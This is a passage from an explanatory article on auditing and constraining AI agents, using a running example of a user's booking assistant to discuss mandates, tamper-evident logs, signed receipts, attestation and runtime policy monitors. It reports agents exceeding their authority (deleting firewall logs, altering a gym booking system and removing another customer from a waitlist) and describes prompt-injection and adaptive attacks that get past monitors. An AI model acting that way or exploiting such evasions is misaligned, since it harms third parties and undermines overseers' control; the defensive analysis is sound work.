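The assistant also writes the mandates that Ana signs. If it misread 60 as 600 and she didn't notice, her signature would be evidence that she approved the larger figure. AP2 forbids an agent to try a second purchase under the same open mandate unless the first was rejected, but it relies on the agent to obey. If the agent broke the rule, two clinics could each receive a valid mandate and might not find out about each other, although the company that releases the card details could notice.

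AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long anyone must keep the mandates, or how an auditor can obtain them. It also doesn't address how one agent passes a mandate to another, so it would not cover Ana's booking if her assistant had also asked the clinic's agent to pay.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs the agent's identity into the headers of web requests. Eco describes it as a complement to AP2, which doesn't establish who the agent is. A merchant could use both to know which agent was calling and what the user had approved. PayPal has outlined a plan to include mandates in the messages that banks and card networks already exchange, which might give merchants better protection in disputes. PayPal reported no disputes that mandates had settled.

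### A valid token and the wrong email

The email at action 10 would pass every check described so far. The token is valid, it names Ana and the run, its scope includes sending mail, and Ana asked for a note to this recipient. The token proves that she let the assistant send email. An auditor can show that she didn't want her diagnosis in this email only by comparing its text with her original request.

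The logs would look the same if a message in Ana's mailbox had misled the assistant. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the necessary authority gets the program to misuse its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a case in a purchasing department. A company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and the company takes longer to discover the attack.

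In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to also "clean up the firewall logs". The employee doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

Reece recommends asking two questions about every request: whether the agent may perform this kind of action, and whether the person it acts for is entitled to the particular thing it would change. Asking the second question would have prevented the deletion of the firewall logs. It should also have prevented an incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August, after ABC News reported it. An AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The user could not have authorised the removal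 anyway, because they had no right to the other customer's place.

Neither question helps with Ana's email, because the assistant is allowed to send mail and the mailbox is hers. Reece explicitly leaves misuse of legitimately granted authority to other defences. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out a mailbox containing a referral letter.

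### Approvals that nobody reads

An operator could have the assistant show Ana each email before sending it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and want the system's designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need it.

For an audit, the approval has to belong to one exact action. "Ana approved an email at 14:20" is not enough, since the assistant drafted two. Reece would tie the evidence to the action, its arguments and the user, and let it work only once. One way to do so is for Ana's phone to sign a hash with a key $k$ that the assistant can't use:

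$$\alpha = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(\text{tool} \,\|\, \text{arguments} \,\|\, \text{user} \,\|\, n)\big)$$

where $n$ is a number that the phone never repeats. Had Ana approved the first draft, her approval would not fit the reworded email, which has different text and therefore a different hash. The mail service could refuse to send it.

Such a signature establishes which text the phone was supposed to display, but not that the text appeared on the screen or that Ana read it. She might have approved nine harmless requests that morning and tapped "yes" on the tenth out of habit. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue and warn that users may grant permissions without a proper review, but they don't report how often this happens with agents. A high approval rate would not prove fatigue, because a user with a good assistant has reason to approve nearly everything. Better evidence would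 come from logging how long each request stayed on the screen, or from occasionally inserting a request that a careful reader would reject.

Fewer prompts would probably help. South and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about actions the rules neither allow nor forbid. The difficulty is then in writing rules that separate routine actions from those the user should review. If the operator's rules class emails to known contacts as routine, Ana won't be asked to approve the one that names her diagnosis.

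### Withdrawing permission during a run

Ana might also cancel the task, say at 14:05, after the assistant has handed the booking to the clinic's agent but before that agent has reserved anything. The operator can cancel the assistant's own token at once, but if the clinic's agent received its token in an exchange, that token may keep working. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, and they treat passing on a cancellation as optional. Tokens in their examples last between one minute and one hour, so the clinic's agent could go on using Ana's withdrawn permission for that long.

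Services can prolong the problem by reusing old authorisation decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can keep using the stored approval. The directorate and its partners recommend checking every request afresh at a central decision point.

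That advice is hard to follow between companies, because a central check would require the call to the operator that Reece wants to avoid. Reece instead proposes that each service keep a signed list of withdrawn permissions and refuse requests once its copy gets too old. If the clinic accepts copies up to ten minutes old, its agent could reserve a slot at 14:09 without Ana's permission and still follow the clinic's own rule. To decide who was at fault, an auditor would need to know when Ana cancelled, when the operator published the cancellation and how old the clinic's copy was. A log of permission changes at the operator would contain only the first two.

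### What public services can check

The World Bank has looked at the same problem from the side of governments, whose services may soon receive applications and payments from citizens' agents. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, presented on 11 November 2026:

| What a service has to establish | Rating of existing infrastructure |
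|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this specific action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

The ratings apply to public infrastructure, and for payments AP2 already offers part of an answer to the last question. The ratings still fit Ana's case quite well. Her mail provider can be confident that she logged in and approved the assistant, but it has no way to tell whether she authorised a particular email.

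Eichholtzer also listed what every grant of authority should record: the person it concerns, who granted it, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the parties must act jointly, its validity and current status, and whether the actor may pass it on. The sample token for Ana's email covers only some of this. It doesn't distinguish the person concerned from the person who granted the authority, which would matter if Ana were booking for her child. It also doesn't record whether the assistant may involve another agent.

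A government service could keep these grants itself, look them up in an official register, or accept a signed credential presented by the agent. Finland's Suomi.fi service is already such a register and lets other services check in real time whether one person may act for another. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, set up a focus group on trust and identity for agents in July 2026 and scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris. The group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its proposals to bodies that can. The World Bank advises governments not to wait for standards, and to start by testing a single kind of transaction, from the grant of authority to its withdrawal.

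## Protecting records from alteration and invention

Evidence of what Ana authorised is of little use if the operator can rewrite the log of what its assistant did next. The operator has a motive to do so, because action 9 in the log is a blocked attempt by the assistant to email her diagnosis to her manager. Several techniques make it harder to delete that entry unnoticed, and each addresses an attack that the previous one does not.

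### Chaining and signing entries

In a hash chain, an edit to one entry also changes every later hash. Suppose the operator changes entry 9 from "blocked" to "draft saved". With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the end of the log would change like this:

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after the edit | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Paid 55 euros | `3f9a` | Paid 55 euros | `3f9a` |
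| 9 | Email with referral letter, blocked | `c07e` | Email draft saved | `51d2` |
| 10 | Email sent | `88b4` | Email sent | `e613` |

If Ana's phone saved `88b4` on the day of the booking, that hash no longer matches the operator's log.

Sharif's proposed log format chains its records in this way. Two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order, which would change the hash, so software first puts every record into one standard form. An operator could still delete the last few records and leave a chain that passes the check, because no remaining record depends on them. The draft therefore ends each session with a closing record containing the number of records and a hash of the whole session. It recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system, because the operator could otherwise hide the deletion by writing a new closing record.

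A broken chain can result from a crash or storage fault as well as from tampering. Sharif's draft lists all of these causes, but under it verifiers are still supposed to flag any mismatch as tampering. If Ana's log breaks at entry 9, an auditor still has to find out whether the server crashed at that moment.

Signatures stop people who can write to the log's storage but don't have the signing key, such as an intruder in the database, from forging entries. Standardising, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds in total, according to Sharif. But the draft uses the agent's own key, so an attacker who takes over the agent could get it to sign false entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead want a separate auditing service to sign the records with its own key.

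An intruder who steals the key could also re-sign old entries. Schneier and Kelsey described an early scheme that protects everything the machine logged before the break-in. In simplified form, the machine protects entry $i$ with a secret $k_i$, computes the next secret from it and deletes the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

An intruder who finds $k_{10}$ can compute all later secrets, but can't run the hash function backwards to get $k_9$. A trusted party that kept the first secret can recompute the whole series and check every entry. The scheme doesn't work against an operator who was dishonest from the beginning, because that operator could have copied the first secret.

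### Proving that an entry is in the log

An operator with many customers may keep all their records in one log. To check an entry in a hash chain, Ana would have to work through everything that came after it, including other people's records. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. If $\ell_i$ is the hash of entry $i$, the root for four entries is:

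$$R = H\big(H(\ell_7 \,\|\, \ell_8) \,\|\, H(\ell_9 \,\|\, \ell_{10})\big)$$

To prove that entry 9 is in the log, the operator gives Ana the entry, the hash $\ell_{10}$ and the combined hash of $\ell_7$ and $\ell_8$. She computes the root from these and compares it with the root she already has. This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs one hash for each level of the tree. A million entries need 20 levels, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes up:

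$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil \times 32 = 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree-based log for settings where nobody trusts the company that runs it. Auditors challenge the company to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what they saw earlier.

A log that has grown from four entries to eight gives a simple example of the second proof. The old root is now the hash of the new tree's left half. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and Ana's phone combines that hash with the old root it saved. If the result matches the new root, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first four entries.

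Crosby and Wallach reported that their log handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. They also stressed the importance of carrying out the audits. A tree reveals tampering only if someone keeps old roots and asks for proofs. Ana is unlikely to do this by hand, so her phone would have to do it.

*Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points out that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same kind of tree. Browsers use a certificate to identify which public key belongs to a website. If a careless or dishonest issuer gives a fraudster a certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find it in the logs and report it.

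### Showing different people different histories

An operator can also keep two trees, which is called equivocation. It might show Ana a log that contains action 9 and show her insurer's auditor one that doesn't. Both logs would have valid signatures and pass every inclusion and consistency check, because each is internally consistent. Ana and the auditor would discover the equivocation only by comparing roots, but the two signed roots would then be strong evidence against the operator.

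Independent organisations called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness keeps a copy of the last root it saw from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof is valid. Ana's phone and the auditor then reject any root without enough witness signatures. The witnesses don't need to see any of Ana's data. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol.

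If there are $n$ witnesses and a valid root needs $k$ signatures, two conflicting roots can both be valid only if at least $2k - n$ witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. If only two signatures were required, the operator could get two conflicting histories signed without any dishonest witnesses, by showing one history to two witnesses and the other to two different witnesses.

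The IETF has turned this approach into a general standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

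Certificate Transparency fits this description, with certificates as the statements. SCITT's own examples, such as a company's statement that it has tested a program for security flaws, come from software supply chains. But the service can register a statement without interpreting it, and the issuer may encrypt it, so a statement could also be the log entry for Ana's email. Kühlewind and Birkholz want operators to register important agent records this way before the records leave the operators' systems. In May 2026, Figuera found no draft from the SCITT working group that covered agents' tool calls.

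### What the integrity levels leave out

The four integrity levels from *Auditable Agents* correspond to the simpler of these techniques:

| Level | What it prevents or exposes | What Ana's operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Edit or delete action 9 |
| 1: append-only | Deleting or reordering entries | Change the content of an entry |
| 2: hash-chained | Edits, if someone outside kept a hash | Rebuild the chain, if nobody did |
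| 3: signed | Edits by anyone without the key | Sign a doctored log with its own key |

Few systems rise above the lowest level of this scale. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

The scale ranks techniques without considering who controls them. An operator that signs its own log reaches the highest level, while an append-only store run by an independent company gets level 1. Yet the operator would probably find the independent store harder to alter. The scale also omits witnesses. An auditor should therefore also ask who holds the signing key and who outside the operator has a copy of the latest hash or root.

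Even with witnesses, a log can be false from the start. If the assistant emails health data but records action 10 as "email sent, no health data", the hashes, signatures and witnesses will preserve the false entry. If the software never records action 9, entry 10 follows entry 8 and every proof is still valid. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't prevent issuers from being dishonest, though it helps hold them accountable. Preventing false or missing entries requires a different recorder, either one outside the operator's control or one the agent can't bypass.

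### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera proposes that the service that receives an agent's request should make the record. The mail provider would sign a receipt for Ana's email, encrypt it so that only she can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. Ana creates a pair of encryption keys. The server that issues the assistant's access token puts her public key in the token and signs it.
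2. The assistant sends the token with its request. The mail provider checks the token's signature and reads Ana's public key from it.
3. The provider sends the email or refuses to.
4. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt with Ana's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
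6. It submits the receipt to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

Ana later computes a hash of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain that hash. For each receipt, she checks the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed, looks up the provider's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The token carries Ana's key because an assistant under an attacker's control could give the provider a different key, and Ana wouldn't be able to read the receipts. The assistant can't replace the key inside the token without invalidating the issuer's signature.

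Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent and all the operator's systems, but has neither Ana's private key nor the signing keys of honest services. At least one service that the agent calls must also be honest. The protocol also depends on the token issuer, although Figuera doesn't list this as an assumption. If the operator issued the tokens, it could put its own encryption key in them. This isn't a problem for Ana's email, because the mail provider issues the token.

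Finding the receipts may be harder because Ana needs the exact token the assistant used. The operator's app normally holds that token and replaces it regularly. An operator that wanted to hide the email could refuse to give it to her, so the provider would have to send her the token or its hash.

Receipts need little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however long the email is. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include reaching a real log. The provider can submit the receipt after answering the request so that the assistant doesn't have to wait.

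Figuera also deals with stolen signing keys. A thief who has the mail provider's key could put any time on a forged receipt, including one before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time the log added the receipt, and rejects the receipt if the provider had already withdrawn the key. Sello can still accept forgeries that the thief logs before the withdrawal.

For Ana's complaint, the receipt would show that the provider accepted an email at a certain time under her assistant's token. It would contain only a hash of the request, so an auditor would also need a copy of the email. Action 9 would have no receipt, because the harness blocked that email before it reached the provider. If the assistant had worked in Ana's logged-in browser, it wouldn't have presented a token, and the provider wouldn't have had a key to encrypt with.

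Missing receipts are the main weakness. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipts, so Ana can't tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. The log might also return ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, Ana could download and search the whole log, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. The current version of Sello doesn't guarantee completeness.

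A public log also reveals something about Ana even though the receipts are encrypted, because anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. An observer could learn that somebody's agent contacted a physiotherapy clinic at about 14:00 and, if one token covered several services, which other services the agent contacted.

Other projects already issue receipts for agents, but Figuera's survey of seven found that the signer is usually the agent's own platform or a program the operator runs. Figuera's summary is a little unfair to one of them, Signet, because it omits signing by the receiving service. The paper describes a version of Signet in which MCP servers sign their responses with their own keys.

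### Why services would issue receipts

No service issues Sello receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to. They would have to write the software, manage another signing key and submit a receipt for every request. A receipt can also be evidence against the service that signed it. If the clinic's agent reserved Friday instead of Thursday, the receipt would prove the clinic's mistake.

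Regulation could change this. Figuera suggests that regulators could name a receipt format for meeting the EU AI Act's logging and retention duties. But those duties apply to companies that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems. Ana's mail provider only receives requests from such a system, so requiring it to issue receipts would take a broader law.

Payments look more promising. Figuera suggests that payment systems for agents could settle only with services that issue receipts. AP2, Google's payment protocol, already has the clinic and its payment processor return signed receipts. A clinic that wants to be paid has a reason to comply. Figuera's third possibility is that users will prefer, and pay more for, services that issue receipts. This seems the least likely to work for Ana, who chooses a clinic for its physiotherapists and its prices.

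### Recording beneath the agent

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a recorder that works without help from services. The recorder, PunkGo, runs on the user's own computer and is meant to give people a complete, verifiable history of what agents did there. Only PunkGo may write to the log. Agents must submit their actions to it, and it stores them in a Merkle tree.

Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, although it runs as an ordinary program rather than as part of the operating system. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo checks whether the agent may change the action's target, such as a folder. It calculates how much of the agent's budget the action will use and reserves that amount. It then checks the format of the submission, deducts the reserved amount, adds the entry to the log and returns a receipt. The budget is meant to stop an agent from flooding the system with requests.

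The user can also set rules that put certain actions on hold. Ana could require approval for any email to her manager. PunkGo would log the assistant's request and her answer. If she rejected the request, the assistant would still lose 20% of the reserved amount, which discourages it from asking repeatedly.

Zhang defines five properties PunkGo should always have: the log only grows, it contains every permitted and funded action, its root matches its contents, agents can't exceed their permissions, and no budget falls below zero. Zhang supports these with informal proof sketches and tests. In one test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the inclusion proof failed, as it should. In another, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of which were outside its permissions. PunkGo logged the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without recording them.

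That last result is a problem for an audit, because a rejected attempt can be important evidence. If PunkGo had enforced the rule against Ana's first email by rejecting it, action 9 would again be missing from the log. Zhang argues that the budget makes up for this because every attempt uses some of it. But PunkGo checks permissions before it reserves any budget, so by Zhang's description a rejected action appears to use none. Zhang mentions logging rejections as a possible option.

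On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. It handled roughly 400 actions per second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and took about 19 milliseconds to produce.

These speeds come from tests that began with an empty log. PunkGo reloads all the stored hashes whenever it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical, and an agent performing 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months. Zhang describes the slowdown as an engineering problem with a known solution, which is to load only the hashes that each calculation needs.

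A more basic weakness is that PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions it records. The agent runs a program itself, then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they match the real input and output. If Ana's assistant can reach the mail provider directly, it can send the email and submit a false description of it, or submit nothing. The claim to completeness therefore covers only what agents submit.

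The operator can close this gap by running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside goes through the recorder. The recorder would then send the email itself and log exactly what it sent. Zhang leaves this isolation to whoever runs the agent, and suggests that comparing submissions with the operating system's record of the agent's activity could expose false submissions.

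PunkGo also can't protect the log from someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the user. The log could help Ana check what her assistant did, but her manager would have little reason to trust it if she used it to deny having written a rude email. Sending each new root to outside witnesses would make later changes detectable, but it wouldn't show that the entries were true when PunkGo recorded them.

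### Attesting what software ran

Someone who relies on a recorder run by another party has to know that it is running the right software. Attestation provides evidence of this from secure hardware, such as a protected part of a processor with its own signing key. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The secure hardware stores the result, called a measurement.
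2. The recorder creates a key pair for signing log entries. A verifier, such as Ana's phone, sends it a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the recorder's public key together.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published software.

With $m$ for the measurement, $r$ for the random number and $pk$ for the recorder's public key, the hardware's evidence is:

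$$q = \mathrm{Sign}_{hw}(m \,\|\, r \,\|\, pk)$$

The random number prevents the operator from reusing old evidence, and the public key links the software to the log. If the matching private key never leaves the recorder, any entry with a valid signature came from the software the hardware measured.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation to help an auditor judge whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log to show that the record existed when its issuer registered it. They would allow anything from an agent's own signed claim to full hardware evidence, though these provide very different levels of assurance. They also suggest recording when hardware evidence is unavailable, so that an auditor can see which entries lack it.

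Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's own device, combines the two techniques. When Apple introduced the system in 2024, it promised to publish the servers' software and list the software's measurements in a public append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running listed software can read it. Apple couldn't secretly give one user's data to a server running different software without defeating the hardware's protection or adding that software to the public list.

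This protects users before they send anything, but it doesn't give them an audit trail. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after they answer a request, so an auditor couldn't use them to find out what an agent had asked last week. Users also depend heavily on Apple, which makes the hardware, writes the software and runs the servers.

Attestation can show which model ran if the measurement includes the file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Even then, a hidden message can mislead the assistant without changing the weights or the code, so attestation can't show that the model behaved well.

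| Claim about Ana's run | What attestation can show |
|---|---|
| The operator ran version 4.2 of the harness | Yes, if someone can match the measurement to that version |
| The assistant used the advertised model | Yes, if the hardware measured the weights |
| The harness logged every tool call | Only if someone has also checked its code |
| The assistant told the manager no more than necessary | Nothing |

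The measurement also describes the software as it was when the machine loaded it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program may be able to change what it does without changing the measurement.

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to secure hardware can, in some cases, extract secret keys and use them to forge attestations. This matters because the operator being audited may own the machine that produces the evidence. Renting the hardware from a separate company would help, as long as that company doesn't collude with the operator.

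### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof of inference could let people verify which model produced an output without trusting the hardware. The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each output, the company provides a proof that the committed model computed that output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the company can't feasibly produce a valid proof using a different model.

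The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. zkLLM, a 2024 paper, reports that its proof system took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, ten calls to the model during Ana's run would take almost two and a half hours to prove. Faster methods would shorten this, but leading agents also use much larger models, which take longer to prove.

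For now, such proofs make more sense for an occasional disputed output than for every step of a run. In Ana's case, a proof could show that the advertised model generated the email from everything in its context at the time. An auditor would still need the mail provider's record to show that the assistant sent it.

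## Checking actions against rules as they happen

A signed and witnessed log records what the assistant did, but somebody still has to compare it with the rules. A program can do this at every step as the assistant runs, early enough to stop an email from being sent. Software engineers call this runtime verification. They write a rule in a formal language and feed events from the running system to a monitor. After each event, the monitor reports that the system has kept the rule, that it has broken the rule, or that the events don't contain enough information to decide. The method suits programs whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance, such as an agent built on a language model.

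### Two rules for Ana's assistant

Take two rules:

1. Before every payment, there must be an approval for at least that amount.
2. No email to anyone outside Ana's health contacts may carry a referral letter.

Both depend on earlier events, so they need a language that can refer to the past. Past-time temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $\square$ means "at every step", and $\blacklozenge$ means "now or at some earlier step". $A \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} B$, read "A since B", means that B happened at some point and A has held ever since. The first rule becomes:

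$$\square\, \forall a.\ \big(\mathit{pay}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \exists b.\ (\mathit{approve}(b) \wedge b \geq a)\big)$$

At every step, if the assistant pays an amount $a$, someone must already have approved an amount $b$ that is at least as large. For the second rule, let $\mathit{mail}(p,f)$ mean that the assistant emails file $f$ to person $p$, while $\mathit{added}$ and $\mathit{removed}$ record changes to Ana's list of health contacts:

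$$\square\, \forall p, f.\ \big(\mathit{mail}(p,f) \wedge \mathit{referral}(f) \rightarrow (\neg\, \mathit{removed}(p) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \mathit{added}(p))\big)$$

The monitor needs to store only the highest amount approved so far and the current list of health contacts, so it doesn't have to reread the log at each step.

Suppose the harness passes each proposed tool call to the monitor before carrying it out, and records Ana's request, with its 60-euro limit, as `approve(60)`. Her health contacts are her doctor and both clinics.

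| Event | What the monitor checks | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Nothing yet; it stores the 60 euros | Kept | Kept |
| Actions 1–6: reading, enquiries, hand-off | Nothing, since there is no payment or email | Kept | Kept |
| Action 7: reservation | The event never reaches it, because it happens at the clinic | No result | No result |
| Action 8: payment of 55 euros | 60 is at least 55 | Kept | Kept |
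| Action 9: email with the letter | The manager isn't a health contact | Kept | Broken |
| Action 10: reworded email | The email has no attachment | Kept | Kept |

The harness blocks action 9 and lets action 10 through.

If the harness didn't record approvals, rule 1 would be undecidable at action 8. But a standard temporal-logic monitor treats events missing from the log as not having happened, so it would report the rule as broken. To return "undecidable", it needs information about which kinds of event the harness records. An auditor can report "undecidable", but a monitor in front of the tools has to allow the call, block it or refer it to a person.

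The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that basic past-time logic can't do calculations such as adding up payments, so a monitor that uses it can't check a limit of 200 euros a month. Extended versions of the logic can, and they can also set time limits, such as accepting Ana's consent for only 24 hours.

### Trying the rules on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules like the first one on recorded runs published by other researchers. It used an existing monitor, MonPoly, and five general rules that required prior approval for risky actions such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages. Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in what the agents read. The rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which an attack succeeded,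 but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%).

The false alarms are mostly due to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. A rule against payments without approval therefore flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark that instructs agents to confirm changes with the user, 52.5% of runs contain the user's permission before a change.

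A narrower rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70%. The rule would still stop Ana's payment if she had never paid the second clinic before.

The narrower rule was also easy to bypass. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent itself had requested. This blocked every planted line and left the other results unchanged. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

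### Three systems that stop actions

Kekatos and colleagues checked finished runs, so they never stopped an agent. AgentSpec, Progent and Aegis check calls before they execute.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule has a trigger, some checks and a response. The rule about referral letters might look like this:

```
rule @referral_letter
trigger send_email
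check has_referral_letter
      !to_health_contact
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If both checks return true, the assistant pauses and asks Ana. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. Each check is a small program that receives the user's request and the run so far. It can take earlier events into account, but only if a developer writes the code for that. AgentSpec works inside the agent's loop, and its main version is for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents.

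Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead list the calls that an agent may or may not make, and block everything that no rule covers. In simplified form, Ana's list might contain:

```
allow pay         when payee == "Second Clinic" and amount <= 60
allow send_email  when to == "manager" and attachments == 0
```

A language model writes the first version from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. It can propose changes during the run. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing new:

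$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that meet logical conditions. Suppose the model proposes lowering Ana's limit to 55 euros. The solver looks for an amount that the new limit allows and the old one forbids, finds none, and the change takes effect. If the model proposes raising the limit to 70, the solver finds an amount such as 65, and the change needs approval. A planted message may mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't widen the assistant's permissions without someone's approval.

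Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues describe, applies the operator's policies to every call that passes through it.

| System | Where it intercepts | Its developers' test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Inside the agent's loop | 750 risky coding prompts, 250 risky household-robot tasks, 8 driving scenarios | Stopped over 90% of risky code, all the robot hazards and all the traffic violations |
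| Progent | Between the agent and its tools | AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks of hidden instructions, with GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% |
| Aegis | Gateway in front of the tools | 48 selected attacks and 500 harmless calls | Blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless calls |

The results aren't comparable, because the tests cover different dangers and each team tested its own system. AgentSpec's coding result is also weaker than it appears. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share exceeds 90% only after excluding two categories in which the agent's code lacked the fault that the prompt had asked for.

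*AgentBouncer* (2026) tested AgentSpec on agents that write software, and the results were much worse. With AgentSpec in place, 28.8% of attacks succeeded and 25.9% of harmless tool calls failed. Even without attacks, the agents completed only 63.5% of their tasks. A rule interfered with the small Python scripts that such agents run constantly, so they mostly submitted code they hadn't tested. These results call for some caution because AgentBouncer is a rival defence. But *AgentBouncer* also argues that the 28.8% figure understates how often attacks would succeed, because AgentSpec's rules contain patterns from the same benchmark as some of the attacks.

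Progent has faced an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, justify such tests by pointing to twelve earlier defences. Most had reported almost no successful attacks, but when attackers adapted to them, most failed more than 90% of the time. Those defences tried to make models recognise or resist malicious text, while Progent checks the resulting action.

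The team ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping that the model writing the policy would allow it. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low rate could therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. In the office tasks, which most resemble Ana's, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the tasks involving banking and the chat service Slack.

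In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, but here the small model also wrote the policies. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds similar security tools, and their results haven't been peer reviewed. *guardscope* (2026) counts this test as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, although Shi and colleagues had also tried adaptive attacks on their own system.

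### What false alarms do to a task

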